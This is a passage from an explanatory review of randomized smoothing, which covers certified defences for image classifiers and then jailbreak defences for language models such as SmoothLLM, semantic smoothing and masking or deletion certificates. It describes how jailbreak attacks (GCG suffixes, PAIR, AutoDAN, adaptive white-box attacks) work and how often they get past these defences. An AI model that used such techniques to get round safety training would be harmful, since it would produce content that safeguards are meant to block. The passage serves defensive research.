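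The usual formula still holds if the set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the set. The images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1 form such a set. The formula also holds if invalid copies are repaired instead of discarded, for example by clipping pixel values to the allowed range, because the repair is a fixed step after the noise and so becomes part of the base classifier.

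Khilji and colleagues examined the published image code of AuditVotes, a defence that keeps only copies on which the network is more than 90 per cent confident. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the code's original calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.1 per cent at radius 0.5. The corrected calculation gave 32.0 per cent, less than the 39.2 per cent for an ordinary vote with no filter. In a search over 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the radius that the original calculation would have certified.

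In a second experiment, they designed a non-convex filter for which they could bound the spread of the surviving copies. This let them apply Li and colleagues' divergence bound directly to the shares among survivors. At radius 0.2, this approach certified 892 of 2,000 test images, compared with 725 for the calculation that counts discarded copies and 948 for an ordinary vote over all the copies.

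## 2023–2026: Voting over altered copies of prompts and text

Gaussian noise works on images because an image is a list of numbers. Text is a sequence of symbols. A program can replace one letter with another, but it cannot add 0.1 to a letter. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason why the usual smoothing guarantee doesn't carry over to language models. Researchers have replaced the noise with several kinds of random change:

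- swapping or inserting characters
- masking words, so that the model sees a blank
- deleting words or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads)
- paraphrasing the whole text with a language model

Distance is also measured differently for text. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

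### Refusal as the label

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a request answered anyway. A chatbot returns text rather than a label, so a vote over its answers needs a judge, a function that classifies each response as a refusal or compliance. In the terms used for images, the plain harmful request is the clean input, refusal is its true label, and the jailbreak is the adversarial example. The model and the judge together form the base classifier. The vote recovers the true label if the model refuses most of the altered copies.

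The judge can misclassify responses. A common version searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treats any response without one as a jailbreak. When the changes make a prompt unreadable, the model may reply that the question makes no sense, and this judge then counts the harmless reply as a jailbreak.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from an observation about GCG, an attack that uses optimisation to find a nonsensical string of characters, called a suffix, to put after a harmful request. Changing 10 per cent of the characters in such a suffix could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1 per cent. The defender doesn't know where a suffix is, or whether there is one, so the defence alters the entire prompt:

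1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q per cent of the characters in each. The change can be a swap (new characters at scattered positions), an insertion, or a patch (new characters in one continuous stretch).
2. Run the model on every copy and judge each response.
3. If more than half of the responses comply, the vote is for compliance. Otherwise, including in a tie, it is for refusal.
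4. Return one of the responses that agree with the vote.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Vicuna and 51 per cent of those to Llama 2, two open models. With swaps and more than six copies, it succeeded on fewer than 1 per cent for both. With only two copies and 10 per cent of characters swapped, it succeeded on 13.9 per cent for Vicuna and 3.1 per cent for Llama 2. Suffixes found on Vicuna also worked on up to 29 per cent of requests to five commercial models, and SmoothLLM reduced this to below 1 per cent. For the commercial models, Robey and colleagues reported results for the best combination of q and N, so a defender who has to choose in advance may do slightly worse.

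They also ran a comparison at fixed settings, with ten copies and 5 per cent of characters changed. It included PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes fluent prompts. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR, no defence | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
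| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

A much simpler defence, a filter that rejects improbable-looking text, did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG. The attack's average success rate fell to 0.5 per cent with the filter and 0.75 per cent with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, which succeeded 21 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36 per cent with the filter.

The changes also lower accuracy on ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2 scored 76.7 per cent without the defence. With 5 per cent of characters changed in patches, it scored 58.0 per cent with two copies and 70.3 per cent with twenty, so adding copies recovered much of the lost accuracy. More copies did not help on the science questions of OpenBookQA, where Llama 2's score fell from 33.8 to about 26 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

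### The "k-unstable" assumption

To calculate how often the vote should succeed, Robey and colleagues assume that every suffix is k-unstable for some number k, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and works if fewer have.

Suppose that the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and that the defence picks M positions at random for swaps. The chance that exactly i of them fall within the suffix is

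Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

(The formula printed in *SmoothLLM* has C(M, i) as its first factor, which is a slip. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, give the correct one.) A new character drawn from an alphabet of v symbols matches the old one with probability 1/v, so not every swap is a real change. Let B(i) be the probability that at least k of i swaps are real changes. The chance that the model refuses a single copy is then

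α = the sum of Pr[X = i] · B(i) over all i from k upwards,

and the chance that the vote ends in refusal is the binomial sum used for images, with α as the vote share and ties counted as refusals.

The average prompt in the Llama 2 experiments had 168 characters, including a suffix of 96, and the alphabet had 100 symbols. Changing 5 per cent of the characters means eight swaps, of which 4.6 land in the suffix on average. If it takes five changes to break the suffix, α is 0.51, and a vote over ten copies ends in refusal 66 per cent of the time. Most of that gain comes from the rule on ties. Other values give:

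| Changes needed (k) | 5% changed, one copy | 5% changed, ten copies | 10% changed, one copy | 10% changed, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 1% | under 0.1% | 79% | 99% |

The defence works almost always if the typical number of changes in the suffix exceeds k, and hardly ever otherwise. A defender who doesn't know k cannot tell which case applies.

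This guarantee is much weaker than the Gaussian theorem's, which covers every change within a certain distance, however the attacker found it. The SmoothLLM formula covers only k-unstable suffixes, and an attacker doesn't have to use one. The derivation also ignores the effect that swaps in the request itself can have on the answer.

### Measuring the breaking point

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, using GCG and PAIR prompts for 500 harmful requests. They found no sharp breaking point. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, the curve they fitted to the success rate was

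0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

where k is the number of changed characters. That is about 31 per cent with no changes, 15 per cent after two and 4 per cent after six, and it never falls below 1.3 per cent.

They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak still succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. The lower limit on α becomes (1 − ε) times the chance that at least k swaps land in the suffix. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and the defence changes 10 per cent of the characters. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies to reach a 95 per cent chance of refusal, though three are enough by their formula.

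They estimate ε from a fitted curve that averages over many suffixes, but the binomial formula needs the rate for the particular suffix the defender faces. Suppose that one suffix in twenty survives every alteration and the rest survive none. The average is 5 per cent, as in the worked case, but the vote fails on that one suffix in twenty however many copies the defender makes. Tabacof and Valle saw something similar in images, where nearly all the noisy copies of an ImageNet picture got the same answer. Averages alone can't show whether jailbreaks behave like this.

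### Rewriting the prompt

PAIR's prompts are ordinary English, which a reader or a language model can easily understand despite a few typing errors. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) kept the vote but had the model itself rewrite each copy. They used seven kinds of rewriting: correcting the spelling, changing the verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. They also trained a small network to choose among these for each prompt. It learned to choose summarising or reformatting for suspicious prompts and only light changes for harmless ones.

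They tested 50 harmful requests on several models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Vicuna, using prompts that had all worked without a defence. AutoDAN is an attack that automatically refines jailbreaks written by people. The last column shows the share of instructions in harmless prompts that Vicuna followed correctly.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
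| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Spelling correction | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% |
| Summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Learned choice of rewriting | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

Summaries worked better than spelling correction against fluent jailbreaks, probably because a summary keeps less of the original text and can drop the invented story around a request, which spelling correction leaves in place.

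The defence was less effective when Ji and colleagues ran the attacks against the defended model. PAIR succeeded on 34 per cent of requests to Vicuna, compared with 76 per cent without a defence and 48 per cent with SmoothLLM's swaps. The corresponding rates for AutoDAN were 42, 90 and 56 per cent.

When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, it turned the nonsense suffix into a readable instruction in 83 cases, typically about the tone or format of the answer. People shown a response and two such paraphrases picked the matching one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The suffixes apparently carry some meaning for the model, and that meaning survives paraphrase. Yet paraphrasing still cut GCG's success on Vicuna to 12 per cent, so much of the attack's effect must depend on the exact characters.

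Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches. They damage each copy with random changes and then have it rewritten into normal text, much as denoised smoothing does with images. If the vote is for compliance, the user gets the model's answer to the original prompt, so the damage never shows in the reply. They prove that the vote ends in refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

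α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, this requires α to be at least 0.89. They call the bound tight, but by the exact binomial sum, about 0.70 is enough. They derive a guarantee from this condition by assuming that α rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that the defence changes. But α need not rise at all for a fluent request that keeps its meaning under every alteration.

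### Stronger attackers and newer models

Robey and colleagues built an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a stronger white-box attack on 50 harmful requests. Under this attack, every deterministic defence they tested refused only 0 to 2 per cent of the requests, while SmoothLLM refused 62 to 68 per cent on three open models. SmoothLLM's refusal rate was still far below the roughly 99 per cent in the original tests, although the models and attack settings differ.

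Chen and colleagues doubt that the remaining 62 to 68 per cent is real robustness. Other randomised defences also kept more than 60 per cent under the same attack, even though the attacker could add 20 tokens, which Chen and colleagues consider enough to change the meaning of a request. They suspect that randomness disrupted the attack's search, as it had in early evaluations of image defences, before attackers learned to average over the noise.

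A test on recent models needed no optimisation at all. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open-weight models. Nobody had adapted these prompts to any defence. Four of the models (Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6) refused all of them without help, so a defence could not improve their results and could only make them worse. DeepSeek-R1 did get slightly worse, with 4 per cent of the jailbreaks succeeding under SmoothLLM and 1.5 per cent under rewriting. The other three still refused everything under the defences listed here. The table shows the two remaining models, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, and the average of all six:

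| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Paraphrase and similar rewriting, seven copies | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Masking and refilling, seven copies | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |

On average, SmoothLLM and rewriting were no better than no defence. The defence in the last row has the model fill in randomly masked words before answering. It halved the attack success rate on Granite but raised it on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues point out that the most natural way to fill the gaps in a jailbreak is with words that restore it.

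They also conclude that SmoothLLM can do harm, citing the rise from 24 to 38 per cent on Phi-4. They suggest that character noise disturbs the surface wording that triggers a refusal while leaving the request understandable. The evidence for harm is weak, because a difference of this size would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and the study made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number. The evidence that SmoothLLM has no benefit is stronger.

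SmoothLLM did help against PAIR, whose prompts are also fluent, possibly because PAIR stops revising a prompt once it works. The result may therefore be close to the point where the model would refuse, like an image from a minimum-distortion attack. Prompts that people have shared for months have probably worked in many versions and on many models. If so, they are further from that point, and small changes don't make the model refuse.

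### Certificates for masking and deletion

For text classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list, the vote can provide a guarantee that holds without assumptions about the attack. *RobustMask* (2025) explains that if the defence masks enough words, it will probably hide most of the few that the attacker altered.

A simple version of the argument goes as follows. A text has n words, each copy shows h of them at random, and the attacker has replaced d words. If a copy shows none of the replaced words, it is identical to a copy of the original text. The chance that at least one replaced word is visible is

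Δ = 1 − C(n − d, h)/C(n, h).

The attack can therefore change a label's vote share by at most Δ, so a label with a share above 1/2 + Δ is safe. With four of 40 words visible, Δ is 0.10 for one replaced word and 0.43 for five, so five replacements are harmless if the original share exceeds 93 per cent. With 20 words visible, a single replacement gives Δ = 0.5, and this argument provides no guarantee because the share would have to exceed 100 per cent.

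Useful guarantees therefore need heavy masking, which some tasks tolerate surprisingly well. *MaskPure* (2024) gives figures for RanMASK, an earlier method with a sharper version of this bound, on a collection of news stories sorted by topic:

| Share of words masked | Accuracy | Replacements withstood by the median text |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 |

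A tenth of the words is usually enough to recognise a sports report. It is rarely enough to follow an instruction.

Masking keeps every word in its place, so the argument doesn't cover an attacker who inserts words, as a jailbreak suffix does. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced random deletion to cover insertions, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text, deleting each token independently with a fixed probability. *CERT-ED* also trains the classifier on shortened copies, for the same reason that image classifiers are trained on noisy ones. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adjustable. The certificates cover substitutions and insertions as well as deletions, even though the defence only deletes.

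Suppose an attacker inserts r tokens into a text, and the defence makes each copy by deleting each token independently with probability p. A copy loses all the inserted tokens with probability pʳ, and such copies are distributed exactly like copies of the original text. A label that gets a share s of the votes on the original therefore keeps a share of at least s · pʳ after the attack. If s is 1 and p is 0.9, the label keeps its majority against up to six inserted tokens, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. To guarantee a majority against a 20-token suffix in this way, p must exceed 0.966, so each copy keeps about one token in thirty.

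*RS-Del* includes adjustable decision thresholds, and lowering one can extend the guarantee. If a filter blocks a prompt when at least a tenth of its copies look harmful, then with p = 0.9 the same argument covers 21 inserted tokens, provided that every copy of the original looks harmful. A lower threshold also makes the filter block more harmless prompts.

Chen and colleagues calculated certificates of this type for safety detectors, models that label a prompt as harmful or safe before a chatbot answers it. They adapted the worst-case argument behind the Gaussian theorem to tokens. For a detector based on GPT-4o, with randomly replaced tokens, the average guarantee covered changes to 2.02 tokens anywhere in the prompt. For a detector based on Llama 3, it covered 6.41 substitutions within a reserved stretch at the end. Both figures are well below the 20 tokens in their own attack.

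### A language model with numerical inputs

The Gaussian theorem applies to a language model if the noise is added before the input becomes text. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) used two models with 8 billion parameters to sort network connections into normal traffic and several kinds of attack. The defence adds Gaussian noise to each connection's measurements, such as packet counts and sizes, and a program then writes the noisy values into a prompt. Everything after the noise, including the conversion to text, is part of the base classifier, so the proof for images holds unchanged.

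Li added noise only to the features that an attacker can set directly, 14 out of 25 in one dataset and 25 out of 82 in another, so the guarantee covers only changes to those features. As with images, the models needed training on noisy inputs. At σ = 0.25 and an L2 radius of 0.05, certified accuracy on these two datasets was between 14 and 57 per cent without such training and between 68 and 100 per cent with it.

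Li then compared the certificates, each based on 200 copies, with how well a vote over 20 copies resisted actual attacks. Attack success counts only connections that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

| Dataset and largest change per feature | Attack success, no vote | Attack success, 20-copy vote | Certified accuracy at the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.05 | 16.0% | 8.6% | 67.5% |
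| CIC-IDS-2018, 0.15 | 19.1% | 8.6% | 59.4% |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.05 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 81.7% |
| HIKARI-2021, 0.15 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |

In the first row, the vote withstood 91.4 per cent of the attacks, well above the certified 67.5 per cent. Li calls this a consistency check, not a proof, because the two figures measure different things. A change of 0.05 to each of 14 features can have an L2 length of 0.19, and certified accuracy at that radius is 55.0 per cent. The 91.4 per cent also excludes connections that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If the classifier was right on about 79 per cent of all connections before the attack, as in the certification run, the vote was right on roughly 72 per cent of them under attack.

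The gap between 55 and 72 per cent may be due as much to the attacks as to the certificate. Li prepared the attacks on a different kind of classifier and did not account for the noise. An attack that averaged over the noise could probably narrow the gap, but apart from sampling error it could not push accuracy on those connections below 55 per cent.
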